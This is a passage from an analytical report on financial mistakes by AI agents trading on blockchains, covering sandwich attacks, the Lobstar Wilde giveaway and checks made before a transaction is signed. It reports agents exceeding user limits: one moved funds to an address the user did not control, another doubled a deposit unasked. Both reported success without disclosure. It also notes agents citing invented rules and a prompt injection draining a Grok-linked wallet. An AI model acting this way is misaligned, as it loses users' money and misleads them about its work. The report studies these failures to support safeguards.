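Any estimate of what an agent can lose should include the collateral for its loans, even though that collateral sits outside the wallet. If the agent borrows 7,500 USDC against the user's ETH and sends the USDC to a wrong address, the user has to repay 7,500 USDC to get the ETH back.

Repetition can matter more than the size of each error. If an agent converts the same balance back and forth and loses 2% on each trade, about half the balance will be gone after 35 trades (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). No single trade would look alarming, so the total loss depends on how soon somebody checks.

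### How a loose limit becomes somebody's profit

Suppose an agent receives a quote of 4 ETH for 10,000 USDC and sets a slippage tolerance of 5%. The trade can then go through for as little as 3.8 ETH, so up to 0.2 ETH, worth 500 USDC at the quoted price, can go to someone else. If the user asked for 0.5% and the agent misplaced the decimal point, the mistake raised that maximum from 50 to 500 USDC.

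Someone can collect the difference by controlling the order in which transactions execute. The profit from doing this is called maximal extractable value (MEV). *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) describes one method, the sandwich attack. The attacker sees a pending trade and pays a higher fee to buy the same token first, which raises the price. The user then buys at the higher price, and the attacker immediately sells.

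The table shows an attack on the order above, assuming the pool charges no fee and starts with 990,000 USDC and 400 ETH. Under these assumptions, the quote is exactly 4 ETH.

| Trade | Paid in | Received | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys ETH | 25,848 USDC | 10.178 ETH | 1,015,848 USDC, 389.822 ETH |
| User buys ETH | 10,000 USDC | 3.800 ETH | 1,025,848 USDC, 386.022 ETH |
| Attacker sells ETH | 10.178 ETH | 26,353 USDC | 999,495 USDC, 396.200 ETH |

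The attacker gains 505 USDC, and the user receives exactly the minimum set in the signed transaction. If the attacker's first purchase had been slightly larger, the user's trade would have reverted and the attack would have failed.

The 500 USDC is a maximum, and an attacker may be unable to collect it in a deep pool. A pool fee of 0.3% would cost this attacker about 157 USDC on the two trades, which still leaves a profit. In a pool ten times as large, moving the price far enough would take about 260,000 USDC, and the fees of roughly 1,560 USDC would exceed the gain. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) models the attacker's profit and also finds that thin pools are the attractive targets, and that the victim's slippage tolerance often determines how much the attacker should spend in them. An agent that uses one default tolerance for every token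 therefore takes its largest risk on obscure ones.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on a trade made on May 10, 2025. The trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO and received about 157.4 million units instead of 167.1 million, a loss of 5.8%. The attacker made about $128. If the trader's quote reflected the price before the attack, the slippage tolerance must have been at least 5.8%, or the trade would have reverted.

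A slippage tolerance can also be too tight. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) calculated the tolerance at which a trade becomes worth attacking. For small trades, Uniswap's recommended setting at the time was up to 160 times lower than this threshold, which made trades fail without preventing any profitable attack. A $10 order can safely have a tolerance that would make a $10,000 order in the same pool worth attacking.

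Even a well-chosen tolerance doesn't protect a trader when the quote itself is bad. In March 2026 a person exchanged $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026). Rekt News' *Price Impact Kills* reports that the order's tolerance was only 1.21%.

### What solvers leave for the user

A solver can also keep part of the 0.2 ETH. If it can get 4 ETH for the user's 10,000 USDC, it may deliver 3.8 ETH and keep the rest, unless a rival offers more. Competition between solvers then protects the user better than the signed minimum does.

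The available measurements suggest that this competition usually works, though better on some exchanges than others. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) compared trades on three solver exchanges with simulated trades in a single Uniswap pool, using data from August 2023 to February 2024. For swaps between USDC and WETH, all three typically beat the pool on Uniswap's version 2, by 1% or more on trades above 100 ETH. Only CoW Swap, the trading service of CoW Protocol, consistently beat the version 3 pool. On 1inch Fusion, trades below 1 ETH tended to do worse than the simulated ones. Competition was also thin on UniswapX, where two market makers handled more than 90% of the volume.

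The way an exchange pays its solvers affects who competes. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, studied what happened after CoW Protocol tied the maximum reward for a winning solver to the order's revenue on December 8, 2025. Trading value became concentrated among fewer solvers for large orders, which bring in more revenue, and less concentrated for small orders. The largest solver's share of all trading value rose from 29.6% to 39.5%.

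Users did not get noticeably worse prices on average. Zhang's test could have detected a change of about 0.07%, or 7 USDC on a 10,000 USDC order. That is reassuring for ordinary orders, but an average over 333,264 trades could hide poor results for the few with very loose limits. Neither study compares loose orders with tight ones, so nobody has measured how much of a carelessly set 5% limit a solver would keep.

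### How much traders have lost

In *No Place to Hide*, the largest recent measurement, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks between July 2023 and June 2026. They focused on trades that a private route or ordering rule was supposed to protect. On Solana they found 28.0 million attacks, which earned the attackers $345 million after fees. On Ethereum they found 30,607 attacks on private transactions, with a total profit of about $255,000, and on Arbitrum and Monad they found none. They also found 1.79 million attacks on publicly visible Ethereum trades, with a median profit of around $10.

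Most victims lose little, but a few lose a lot. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports a median loss of $26.85 and a maximum of $2,744.69 among victims of attacks on private Ethereum transactions in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,237 in total, while the attackers made $293,786, so studies that add up attackers' profits can understate the damage.

These attacks are hard to count because ordinary trading can produce the same pattern. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Most of the apparent sandwiches it found were probably not attacks, and the median profit was close to zero. Heimbach and colleagues reduced this problem by including only bots with at least 100 sandwiches, of which at least 60% made money.

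None of these studies identifies which victims were AI agents or whether anyone had misread a request. Some victims may have knowingly accepted a high tolerance to make sure a trade went through. The figures show how much a loose limit can cost in these markets, but they don't measure losses from agents' mistakes.

Mancino and Rezzoli found that more than nine in ten users made another transaction within 60 days of their first sandwich attack, many on the same day, which suggests how easily a loss can recur. The users may not have noticed the loss or may have regarded it as a cost of trading. About 37% switched to a private route within 60 days, but private transactions were becoming more common on Ethereum, so some would probably have switched anyway.

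A trade still needs a sensible minimum for the amount received, even when it uses a setting labeled as protection. After an anti-front-running flag was introduced, attackers sandwiched 21.5 million transactions from users of Axiom, a trading application on Solana. Axiom had attached the flag to 98.5% of them. The flag only governs the order of transactions inside one kind of bundle, and Heimbach and colleagues found that most of these attacks showed no sign of using such bundles.

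### When the market moves before the trade settles

An agent reads a price, builds a transaction, simulates it and then waits for the network to execute it. In the model of Xia and colleagues, a solver plans from the blockchain's state s, but that state may have changed to s′ by the time of execution. The set of outcomes the agent can reach may also have shrunk.

Suppose a user with 12,000 USDC asks an agent to buy 4 ETH and keep at least 2,000 USDC. At 2,500 USDC per ETH, the agent can just do both. If ETH rises to 2,550 USDC before the trade settles, 4 ETH costs 10,200 USDC and the agent can no longer do both. A scheduled payment of 100 USDC from the same wallet would also make the request impossible, even at the original price. A simulation that succeeded a few seconds earlier would not catch either change, because it used the old price and balance.

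If the swap requires 4 ETH for at most 10,000 USDC, it reverts after the price rise and the user loses only a fee. But an ordinary swap doesn't include the 2,000 USDC reserve as a condition. If the scheduled payment goes out first and the price stays the same, the swap will still go through and leave the user with 1,900 USDC.

Price moves in the user's favor create a less obvious risk. If ETH falls from 2,500 to 2,400 USDC while the earlier order with a minimum of 3.8 ETH is waiting, 10,000 USDC would buy about 4.17 ETH at the new price. The gap between that amount and the minimum is worth about 880 USDC, up from 500 before the price fell. An order that stays open for half an hour allows more time for this gap to widen, so an agent should renew the quote and the minimum together.

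A trade can get a worse price than quoted even when no one attacks it. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023) divides the difference between the quoted and actual price into the effects of attacks, collisions with other people's trades, and changes in the pool's reserves. It also estimates what failed swaps would have paid, because leaving them out would make the results misleading. An agent that records only its completed trades would similarly misjudge how well its limits work.

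Delay can also expose a transaction that was private when the agent sent it. A validator sometimes publishes a block that the network then discards, and anyone can read the transactions inside it. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps in discarded blocks. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 of them, about 5%, when the network included the swaps in another block.

### When several agents act together

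Agents can hire other agents to find data, compare prices or carry out trades. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that every step that affects money has to stay within the original user's mandate, so checking only the first authorization isn't enough. Suppose a user allows 1,000 USDC for data in a month, but the first agent tells a purchasing agent that the budget is 1,000 USDC per dataset. If the purchasing agent then buys four datasets for 4,000 USDC, a check against the instructions it received would find nothing wrong.

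This example is hypothetical, and evidence about such chains is scarce. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe 12 ways a failure in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another. They derived these paths by considering pairs of components, and they label three as more speculative because few published works support them directly. The paper studies deliberate attacks, so its paths show where a mistaken constraint might spread but don't measure how often that happens.

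Many agents could also make the same mistake at once, for example because they use the same model or the same default. Suppose ten agents are each quoted 4 ETH for 10,000 USDC in the smaller pool above, and all buy with a 5% tolerance. The first three receive 4.00, 3.92 and 3.84 ETH. The fourth would receive 3.77 ETH, which is below the 3.80 ETH minimum, so its trade reverts, as do the remaining six.

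If the seven agents then get new quotes and retry with the same tolerance, three more trades go through at even worse prices. After two more rounds, the last agent receives 3.36 ETH, 16% less than the original quote, although every trade stayed within its own 5% limit. In a real market, other traders would probably push the price back between rounds. An agent can avoid the problem by comparing each new quote with the first one.

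That calculation shows how a crowd of agents could do damage, but there is no good measurement of such damage. The closest evidence involves a shared input to a lending protocol rather than shared behavior among agents. In March 2026, a single pricing error at Aave caused about $26 million in wrongful liquidations across 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

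Market data shows that other traders can profit from predictable behavior. On the rollup Base, Heimbach and colleagues found three wallets that spent a similar amount of WETH on a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot exploited this pattern by buying each token shortly before the wallets did. In one cycle it paid 0.000688 WETH, waited for a wallet to spend 0.0758 WETH, and sold for 0.000726 WETH, a gain of 5.5%. Outsiders can't normally see pending transactions on Base, but the pattern was regular enough for the bot to trade ahead of the wallets without seeing them.

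The bot earned about $206 before fees from its 239 attacks, and about half of its attempts succeeded. The study calls the victims' trading scripted but does not say that an AI agent controlled it. Still, an agent that buys the same amount at the same minute every day would give other traders the same opportunity, and sending its trades through a private route would not hide the pattern.

### Are blockchain mistakes worse than card or bank mistakes?

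Alqithami's survey, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts irreversible blockchain transactions with requests to an ordinary web service. Card and bank payments also move money, so this comparison doesn't show whether an agent's mistake does more harm on a blockchain than elsewhere.

A payment sent to the wrong recipient is usually harder to recover on a blockchain than through a bank or card network. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a bank can sometimes recover a transfer if it acts before the recipient withdraws the money. Neither remedy is certain when the customer's own agent approved the payment, and bank transfers in particular can be hard to recall. But banks and card networks can at least intervene, whereas someone who sends USDC or ETH to a stranger normally has to rely on the stranger to return it.

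The difference is smaller for a badly priced trade, since someone who buys shares at a poor price through a broker can't normally return them either. But on a blockchain, strangers can often see the order before it executes and place their own trades just before and after it, which is called a sandwich. Attackers also benefit from controlling the exact order of trades. On Ethereum, 98.9% of the sandwiches around publicly visible trades made money before fees, compared with 91.9% of those around private trades, where the attacker has less control over what comes in between.

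Blockchains can also prevent losses that a card payment would not, because transactions are atomic: each takes effect completely or not at all. A card payment goes through even if the shop then delivers too little, but a swap that would deliver less than its minimum reverts, and the user keeps the original tokens. This protection covers only conditions the agent wrote into the transaction, so it stops a swap that would deliver 3.7 ETH when the minimum is 3.8, but not a purchase of the wrong token.

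In Yang and colleagues' staking task, a wrong address made the third transaction fail after the first two had gone through. Atomic execution could have helped. If a smart account had combined all three in one transaction, the failure would have cancelled everything except the network fee. This doesn't work when one of the steps takes place on another blockchain, because the first network can't undo a completed payment if the transaction on the second one fails.

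## What do the known cases of mistaken spending show?

On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about 52.4 million tokens to a stranger on X who had asked for 4 SOL (about $320). SOL is the currency of the Solana blockchain. News reports valued the tokens at from $250,000 to more than $440,000. The agent's creator published a detailed explanation, which makes it possible to compare several proposed causes.

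### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Pash gave it a wallet containing $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash recalls telling the agent to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes a more demanding goal of turning the $50,000 into $1 million without making mistakes. Neither version of the instructions limits how much the agent could give away.

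Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

Pash traces the mistake to a crash. The name of a tool call exceeded a limit of 200 characters, and the agent's session could not continue. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to files before shortening a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash had to start a new session, which still had the agent's files but not its conversation. The files did not mention the LOBSTAR already in the wallet.

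Pash then told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but did not learn that it owned about 52 million of them. When the stranger asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. According to Pash, it mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

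The agent should have sent its balance after the purchase minus its balance before. It had no figure for the earlier balance and in effect used zero, so it sent its whole balance. The network executed the transfer because it was valid.

### A misplaced decimal or a missing balance?

An outside user suggested that the agent had instead meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. Sikder (2026) repeats this as fact in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. This would be a decimal conversion error. The numbers seem to fit, since 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $441 at the reported valuations, close to the $320 the stranger wanted.

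The numbers fit Pash's explanation just as well, though. The agent already held $250,000 to $441,000 worth of the token when it bought about $300 more, so its balance was roughly 800 to 1,500 times the purchase. Sending the whole balance would look like a thousandfold error even if the agent had converted every number correctly.

The decimal theory also doesn't explain why the agent sent its exact balance. A misplaced decimal point would produce that amount only by coincidence, unless the software had cut an oversized transfer down to fit. Pash's explanation accounts for the amount directly, so it is more likely.

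This explanation still depends heavily on Pash's word. The ledger shows how many tokens moved and where they went, but not why the agent chose that amount. The agent's posts don't settle this either. SolanaFloor reports that the agent claimed it had been trying to send $4, not 4 SOL. Either it had also confused dollars with SOL, or it was joking carelessly.

Some traders suspected that the transfer was a publicity stunt. LOBSTAR attracted about $42 million in trading within a day, and the trading fees went to the agent's wallet, which Pash says held over $300,000 by the end of the day. This is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that anyone planned the transfer.

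Pash also rules out an attack. The stranger may well have invented the sick uncle, but asked for only 4 SOL, so the story doesn't explain why the agent sent a thousand times more.

### What were the tokens worth?

The headline figures are quoted values, which multiply the number of tokens by the latest price. The $441,000 figure is based on a price of about 0.84 cents per LOBSTAR token. A seller of a few thousand tokens might have received nearly that price, but a sale of 52.4 million would drive it down sharply. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the quoted value.

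Price impact alone can explain a gap that large. If a constant-product pool holds $44,000 worth of SOL and charges no fee, selling tokens quoted at $441,000 brings in about $40,000. No sale could bring in more than $44,000, because that is all the SOL in the pool. The real sale may have gone through several pools, so this example only illustrates the effect.

The loss therefore depends on what Pash would have done with the tokens. A quick sale would probably have raised about $40,000. A slow one might have raised much more, since new buyers kept arriving. The same tokens later had a quoted value of almost $550,000, but publicity from the mistake helped raise that value, so counting the full $550,000 as a loss would be odd. Pash had also paid nothing for most of the tokens.

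The reported figures differ partly because the price was moving so fast. ForkLog gives a value of about $250,000 and quotes a post in which the agent used the same figure, while Pash puts the loss at roughly $450,000. Anyone comparing such cases needs to know when each valuation was made and, if possible, how much money an actual sale brought in.

### Two smaller cases from a wallet company

Cobo, a company that sells wallet controls, has described two cases in which an agent worked around an obstacle. The first involved a $2 purchase on Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. According to Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026), a user told an agent to buy tokens that would pay out if Spain won. The agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet could not sign the order. It moved the money to an address outside the user's control, bought the tokens from there and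 reported success. The user's balance showed zero, and the user learned where the tokens were only by asking.

The agent bought the right token for the right amount, so a check on those two values would have passed. Nobody had specified that the tokens had to end up at the user's own address, which most people would consider too obvious to mention. They went to another address, and Cobo warns that access to such an address can disappear when the agent's session ends. The user would then lose the tokens permanently.

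In the second case, the user stated the amount explicitly. Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026) reports that on March 26, 2026, the user asked an agent to bet on a rise in the price of bitcoin with 0.1 SOL as margin, the deposit that backs a leveraged bet. At the time, 0.1 SOL was worth $8.32, 20 cents less than the $8.52 the exchange required, so the agent could not carry out the request as stated.

The agent could not carry out the request as given, so it deposited 0.2 SOL without asking and reported success without mentioning the change. About 0.1024 SOL would have been enough. Seven minutes later, the user noticed that the wallet held 0.1 SOL less than expected. The extra deposit still belonged to the user, but it could now be lost on a bad bet.

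Cobo argues that agents put finishing a task ahead of staying within the user's limits. That explanation fits both cases, but they don't prove it. When questioned, the second agent said it should have asked for a slightly larger deposit, but a language model can produce a plausible apology whatever caused the error. The agent had estimated 0.07 SOL earlier in the conversation, so it may have treated 0.1 SOL as a rough estimate.

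Cobo doesn't name the agents or the models, so outsiders can't repeat the trades. The company also has a commercial reason to present such behavior as common, and both articles recommend the kind of independent controls that wallet companies sell. The descriptions are specific enough to take seriously as examples, but two trades worth a few dollars each don't support Cobo's claim of a "repeatable failure pattern".

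In May 2026, an attacker tricked two AI agents into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). This is a different kind of case because the attacker caused the loss deliberately.

### What larger records add about causes

Individual cases can show that a kind of mistake is possible. Lobstar Wilde's transfer shows that an agent can give away a large sum with no attacker involved, and it points to a specific fault that developers can fix. But three cases are too few to show which causes are most common.

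The three known cases may make losses from ambiguous requests look rarer than they are. The intended amount was reasonably clear in all three, but misreadings of ambiguous requests are harder to detect. A user who says "put half my money into ETH" and gets the wrong trade may blame the wording, or never notice.

Records of every agent on a platform avoid some of this bias. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day trading event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' ETH for 12 tokens. Users set five sliders for preferences such as trade size and could add a strategy in ordinary language. The researchers, who also ran the platform, logged each step from the user's instructions to the result on the blockchain.

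These logs can show whether the model made a mistake or the user's request was defective. If a user writes a strategy of holding tokens permanently but sets the slider for a short holding period, the instructions contradict each other. Without the log, the resulting trade may look the same as one made by an agent that misread a clear request.

In tests before the event, some agents also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target instead of a maximum, and kept trading to get back to it. The platform charged 2.3% per swap, so these unnecessary trades were expensive. In an early version, the model cited rules it had invented in 57% of its decisions to sell. After the researchers removed rule-like wording and told the model not to treat its earlier decisions as precedents, the share fell to 3%.

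Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that invented material still appeared when agents traded real money, in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% about three weeks later. These figures are not rates of unintended transactions, because an agent can give a false reason for a trade that its user would have approved.

The same paper covers a later platform, where one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. This agent kept an instruction it should have dropped, whereas Lobstar Wilde lacked a fact it needed. Most accounts on the later platform used simulated money, so many of the mistakes there cost nothing.

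The two platforms also handled conflicting instructions differently. On the first, the sliders limited the effect of a written strategy, so agents on the lowest activity setting traded only somewhat more when their strategy called for more trading. On the second, written strategies routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider. A user who moved to the second platform and relied on the slider could therefore get far more trades than expected.

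Some failures had little to do with how the model read a request. In one 48-hour period on the later platform, 24 of 35 new positions lacked the protective orders they should have had, because the software hit a quota and did not retry. Like the crash before Lobstar Wilde's transfer, this was an ordinary software fault that affected what an agent did with money.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

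A failure rate is the number of unintended transactions divided by the number of transactions that could have gone wrong, and publicized cases don't provide either number. Suppose ten mistakes become public and agents have made a million payments. The failure rate is one in 100,000 if those ten are the only mistakes, but one in 1,000 if only one mistake in a hundred becomes public.

Publicity also depends on factors other than how often agents fail. Lobstar Wilde already had thousands of followers when it made its transfer, and Cobo publicized its cases while promoting controls on agents. Someone who loses $8 through an agent's mistake has little reason to tell anyone.

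Incident databases have the same gaps and can add errors about causes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports and uses AI to summarize them. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes Lobstar Wilde's transfer to a misread request for a small donation. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but misjudged its own balance. A count of misread requests based on this database would therefore include a case that probably doesn't belong. The count would also need to exclude OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), because no agent was spending a user's money.

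OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) gives the dollar volume of payments but no count of errors, so it doesn't show how often agents misspend. Nor is it meaningful to express Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 as a share of the $73 million (0.6%). The $73 million covers payments in USDC, while the $441,000 is the value of the LOBSTAR tokens the agent gave away at their quoted price, which no buyer would have paid for all of them.

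A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents made the transactions users wanted. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of transactions at the first platform settled successfully, but they counted only transactions that had passed the platform's checks and gone out to the network, so a purchase of the wrong token could count as a success. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, but losses are also a poor measure of mistakes because a user can lose money on exactly the trade they asked for.

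No one knows how often agents make mistakes, and this already matters to people who want to insure against them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a proposal for an underwriter to charge a premium and compensate users when an agent fails. The researchers who proposed it acknowledge that the main obstacle will be building accurate models to price the risk.

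A better estimate would come from checking a random sample of transactions against what their users had asked for, whether or not anyone had complained. The sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 3,000 of the roughly 300,000 blockchain actions at the first platform and found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or about 300 unintended actions in three weeks.

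The result would also apply only to agents with similar powers. Agents on that platform could swap tokens but not withdraw funds, so none of them could have sent 52 million tokens to a stranger.

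## Can constraints be checked before a transaction is signed?

Software can look for mistakes after the user makes a request and before the wallet signs the transaction. Checking a sample of past transactions would show how often agents misspend, but it wouldn't recover the money. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. Ordinary code can confirm that no field is missing, and a solver can test whether all the constraints can hold together. The agent can then ask the user about anything still unresolved. Next, software can simulate the transaction and compare the result with the constraints. A final safeguard makes the wallet sign only the version that passed.

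### Required fields, units and missing limits

For a swap, the first check might require the network, both token addresses, the amount, the recipient, a minimum output, a deadline and a limit on price impact. Every number needs a unit and an acceptable range, and an invalid value should stop the trade. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, a plan with an invalid limit doesn't execute, because ignoring the bad value would remove the protection without warning.

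Algithami's proposed Transaction Intent Schema would let one wallet apply this check to orders from any agent, but it is part of a research roadmap, not a tested standard. The schema would be more useful if it also labeled which values came from the user and which the model guessed.

Koan-Safe, the repair system that Kumar and colleagues built, adds missing limits to a transaction plan instead of rejecting it. Ordinary code first extracts the tokens, the amount and other details from the request. The plan is then drafted by fixed rules or a language model. In a hybrid version, the model drafts the plan and software fills its gaps with the extracted details. Finally, a repair layer adds any safety steps and limits that are still missing, such as a slippage tolerance, a price-impact limit and an expiry time.

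Kumar and colleagues tested the same saved drafts with the repair layer off and on, because a model can write a different plan each time and separate runs might differ by chance. Each version of the system made between 14 and 17 trades above the 5% cap on price impact without the layer, and none with it. For the hybrid version with Gemini, the number of complete plans with all protections rose from one to 50 out of 75 when the layer was on.

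Users did not always get the trades they wanted. With the repair layer on, the hybrid version with Gemini completed 26 trades, blocked 19 because of their price impact and left seven limit orders unfilled. The remaining requests had missing or invalid inputs or needed something the test could not simulate. Blocking a trade protects someone who would have lost 9%, but they still have to find a larger pool or trade a smaller amount.

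The repair layer adds a limit only if the plan has none, so it keeps an existing limit even if that limit is too loose. Kumar and colleagues tested four trade sizes with each of nine threshold settings. In two of the 36 cases, a trade above the cap went through. They then added fixed caps of 3% on price impact and 1% on slippage, and the same 36 cases produced 16 safe trades, 20 blocked trades and no unsafe ones. They designed the caps after seeing the failures, so the second run confirms that the fix works on those cases but is weak evidence that it would work on new ones.

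The caps also leave the amount alone, so Koan-Safe can keep a wrong amount and add sensible limits to it.

### How a solver finds a contradiction

A complete order can still be impossible. Suppose a user types "sell 1,000 of my 1,000 USDC and keep 200". Let b be the starting balance, x the amount sold and r the amount left, all in USDC. Then:

b = 1,000
x = 1,000
r = b − x
r ≥ 200

A constraint solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that none exist. Here, substituting the values of b and x gives r = 0, which contradicts r ≥ 200, so the solver reports the conditions as unsatisfiable. Many solvers can also list the conditions that conflict. The balance is a fact and r = b − x is arithmetic, so only x = 1,000 and r ≥ 200 can change. Both came from the user, so the agent can ask the user, "Should I sell 800 USDC, or all 1,000?"

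Running the solver again without the fixed balance shows whether a deposit would help. A balance of 1,200 USDC satisfies "sell 1,000 USDC and keep 200", but no balance satisfies "sell all my USDC and keep 200", because selling everything leaves nothing to keep.

The same method works for prices. "Buy 0.4 ETH for at most 800 USDC" becomes 0.4p ≤ 800, where p is the price of one ETH in USDC. If p is left as an unknown, the solver can find the highest price that meets the limit, which is 2,000 USDC, and the agent can tell the user that it would be waiting for ETH to trade at or below that price.

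A single subtraction would have caught the first contradiction, but a solver is more useful when several rules interact. Suppose the user has 1,000 USDC and wants to spend 500 on ETH, spend 400 on another token, and keep 200. Any two of these goals fit within the balance, but all three need 1,100 USDC, so a program that compared the rules in pairs would miss the conflict.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a solver called Z3 to check an agent's transactions against a policy on losses. Ghosh concedes that hand-written code could decide the current policy, but the solver lets a developer add rules, such as a minimum holding of stablecoins, without working out every combination by hand. It also returns an example of what would go wrong, such as the prices at which a trade would lose too much.

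A solver can only test conditions that the language model has written down. If the model omits the instruction "keep 200", the remaining conditions are still consistent, so the solver finds no conflict.

Koan-Safe uses simpler rules. It asks the user when a request is missing a token, or when a transfer between blockchains has no destination or has the same source and destination. These rules caught nine of the 12 requests that needed a question. They require almost no computation, because the software can ask before it calls a language model. But "put half my money into ETH" would trigger none of them, since it names a recognizable token.

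### Simulating the transaction

Ghosh's system runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain, records what changed, and restores the copy. The record includes the wallet's balances, the remaining token allowances, the recipients of any money, and the owners of contracts the wallet controls. The system can then test these results, a stronger check than confirming that the transaction ran without an error.

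A rule that covers the whole wallet can catch a loss even if nobody wrote a constraint for that trade. In Ghosh's tests, the rule limited a transaction's loss to 3% of the value sent plus $25, and the solver had to show that this limit held for every combination of token prices within 0.5% of their reference values.

Suppose an agent sells 1,000 USDC in the large pool from the earlier example and the simulation shows 0.3984 ETH coming back. The least favorable prices are $1.005 per USDC and $2,487.50 per ETH, so the loss is

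1,000 × 1.005 − 0.3984 × 2,487.50 ≈ $14.

The loss limit is 0.03 × 1,005 + 25 ≈ $55, so the trade passes. In the small pool, the trade returns only 0.3626 ETH, a loss of about $103, so the system refuses it, although the agent's slippage tolerance would have allowed it. But the fixed $25 makes the rule weak for small payments, because a $20 trade could lose everything and still pass.

A simulation reflects the state of the blockchain only at the moment it runs. Ghosh ran 50 scripted attacks that changed prices, contracts or fees after the check, and a version of the system that relied on simulation alone prevented none of them. Ordinary trading can also move a price after the check, though Ghosh didn't measure how often that happens.

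The full system deals with the gap by writing conditions into the transaction. For the swap in the large pool, the wallet would accept the result only if its USDC fell by no more than 1,000 and its ETH rose by at least

0.99 × 0.3984 ≈ 0.3944 ETH.

The 1% allows for small price movements. Before signing, the solver must also prove that every outcome within these bounds obeys the loss rule. A smart account then checks the bounds in the same transaction as the swap, and the whole transaction reverts if any check fails. None of the 50 attacks made money against this version. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defense, so the result shows how the mechanism works but doesn't predict its success rate in real use.

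The balance conditions limit how much a balance changes during the transaction, not what remains afterwards, so they would not protect a 2,000 USDC reserve if a scheduled payment went out just before the swap. The smart account would also need a condition that sets a minimum final balance.

These checks added a median of about 41,000 units of gas, or roughly $1 at 10 gwei per unit and $2,500 per ETH. The system allowed 117 of 120 harmless scenarios and refused three swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. Those swaps would have cost the user between 2.2% and 2.6% at the reference prices, which was within the 3% limit, but more than 3% at the least favorable prices.

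A clean simulation can also make a reviewer too confident. Ghosh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve or reject transactions, with and without simulated results. Without the results, the model rejected all five swaps that had a minimum output of zero and would then have lost money to a sandwich attack, but with them it approved one. The results also led it to approve all five trades through a contract whose owner later changed its code, up from two. These samples are small, but the reason is fairly clear. The simulation runs on a private copy of the blockchain where nobody else is trading, so a missing minimum makes no difference there.

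### Tying the approval to the signature

These checks are useless if the agent can change the transaction afterwards. In Cobo's second case, the user asked to deposit 0.1 SOL and the agent sent 0.2. Mao and colleagues also warn that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and then make a mistake when encoding it or converting its units.

A wallet can prevent changes to a transaction after it has been checked by using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the transaction's data. Changing one digit of the amount produces a different hash. The software that checks the transaction signs a decision containing the hash. Before execution, the wallet recalculates the hash and rejects the transaction if the two don't match. The decision also needs an expiry time and should work only once, because otherwise an agent could reuse an old approval after the price has changed.

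Karanjai and colleagues proposed PACE (Policy-Attested Contract Execution) in August 2026. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a signed policy decision ties the approved intent and the simulation report to the exact bytes that will execute, and a smart account enforces the authorization. Koan-Safe has no such link, so its design doesn't guarantee that the wallet executes the repaired plan. Algithami proposes a standard Policy Decision Record that would let outsiders verify how a system enforced its rules.

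Approving a transaction's exact bytes can be inconvenient when prices are moving. If a quote expires and the agent needs a new minimum output, the hash changes and the transaction must be approved again. The user can instead approve a range of transactions in advance. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, a 2025 proposal, the user signs a mandate that states the conditions for later payments, and an "Intent Proof" ties each payment to that mandate. One of its sample policies lets an agent spend up to 10 USDC a day on cloud services. The agent can adjust each payment within that limit, but the policy would also allow it to buy the wrong cloud service for 9 USDC.

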